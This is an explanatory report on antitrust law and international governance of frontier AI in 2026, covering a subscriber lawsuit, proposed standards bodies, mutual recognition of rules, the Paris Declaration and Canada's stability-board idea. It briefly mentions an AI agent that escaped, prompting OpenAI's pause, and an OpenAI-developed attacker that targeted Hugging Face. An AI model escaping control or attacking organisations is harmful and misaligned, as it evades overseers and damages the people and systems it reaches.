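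Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

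The claim looks weak on those facts alone. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Competitors are also allowed to jointly ask the government for a law that would slow them all down. A company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did in September after an agent escaped, hasn't made an agreement with a rival.

A signed pact to delay new models would be much riskier under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that a pact had cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million.

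Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test methods or warn each other about attacks. But it only indicates when the government is likely to sue and wouldn't stop a private suit like the subscribers'.

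The companies have also discussed creating a standards body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one that would test the most powerful models. Developers would provide most of its funding and independent experts would sit on its board, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. He based the proposal on FINRA, which American brokers fund to regulate themselves. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to set up their own authority, after first wanting federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

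The comparison with FINRA leaves out that its power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokers to join it, and a government agency approves its rules. A private AI authority could test its members' models but couldn't stop a company that refused to join. If the members agreed to withhold any model that failed, they would again risk violating antitrust law. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all support independent testing and a US-led body but disagree about Washington's role. That disagreement matters because the body would need government backing to work.

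### Recognising each other's rules

Governments can reduce duplication without writing a common law if each accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. In a 2025 letter, Lehane asked California to treat any developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Of the two arrangements in that request, the Code covers most of what SB 53 requires and goes further in places, while a federal testing agreement has no comparable duty to publish a framework. A company could therefore have replaced a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement that either side could probably end. Accepting one set of rules in place of another is safe only if they are about equally strict, because otherwise companies will choose the weakest. Illinois's law handles this better because it lets the state accept a federal substitute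 only if the substitute requires substantially equivalent audits.

In a more modest version, governments would accept documents prepared for another jurisdiction instead of recognising its whole law. California could accept a copy of the incident report a developer sends to the AI Office and still decide for itself whether the developer had broken Californian law.

### The Paris Declaration and the Nordic call

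Recognition is easier when everyone measures the same things. In the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and build a shared public repository. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France and Japan among the governments, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies. The developers also promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which goes beyond any of the American state laws.

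The declaration has no penalties or deadlines, and much of its wording is cautious. On incidents, for example, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Google, Meta and xAI didn't sign. Still, a common way of classifying incidents would be useful even among the signatories alone, because they include both OpenAI, which developed the attacker in the year's best-known case, and Hugging Face, which was the victim.

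Finland and Norway had asked for more in September. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories include Germany as well as non-European countries such as Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

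Neither the United States nor China signed the call or the Paris Declaration. At the same UN meeting, the US government rejected any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Most leading developers are based in the two countries, and an institution that couldn't inspect their data centres would have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

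### Canada's Technology Stability Board and the EU's pact

Canada's proposal resembles the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, once chaired. Its decisions aren't legally binding. Members agree on standards, apply them through their own regulators and review one another's progress. The consultancy Eurasia Group had earlier suggested a similarly inspired "Geotechnology Stability Board".

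The main attraction of this design is that it could start without a treaty. But the finance board coordinates central banks and regulators that can already order a bank to hold more capital, and few governments have an equivalent power over frontier developers. Even if a technology board agreed on an excellent test, most members would have no legal way to make a company take it.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts on 22 September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Asked a day later whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*). On 3 December he was still calling for a body to be set up very quickly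 (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

Altman has proposed a US-led forum that would give its technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Access to the best models would give them a stronger reason to join than a declaration does. But members would depend on Washington for that access, and the export directive of June 2026 showed how quickly it can disappear.

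The EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Brussels hopes the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make a deal more likely, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. That hope may be premature, because Congress can't negotiate a treaty for the president and a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. If it could overcome or avoid a veto, Congress could instead pass an American law close enough to the European one for each side to accept the other's test results and reports.
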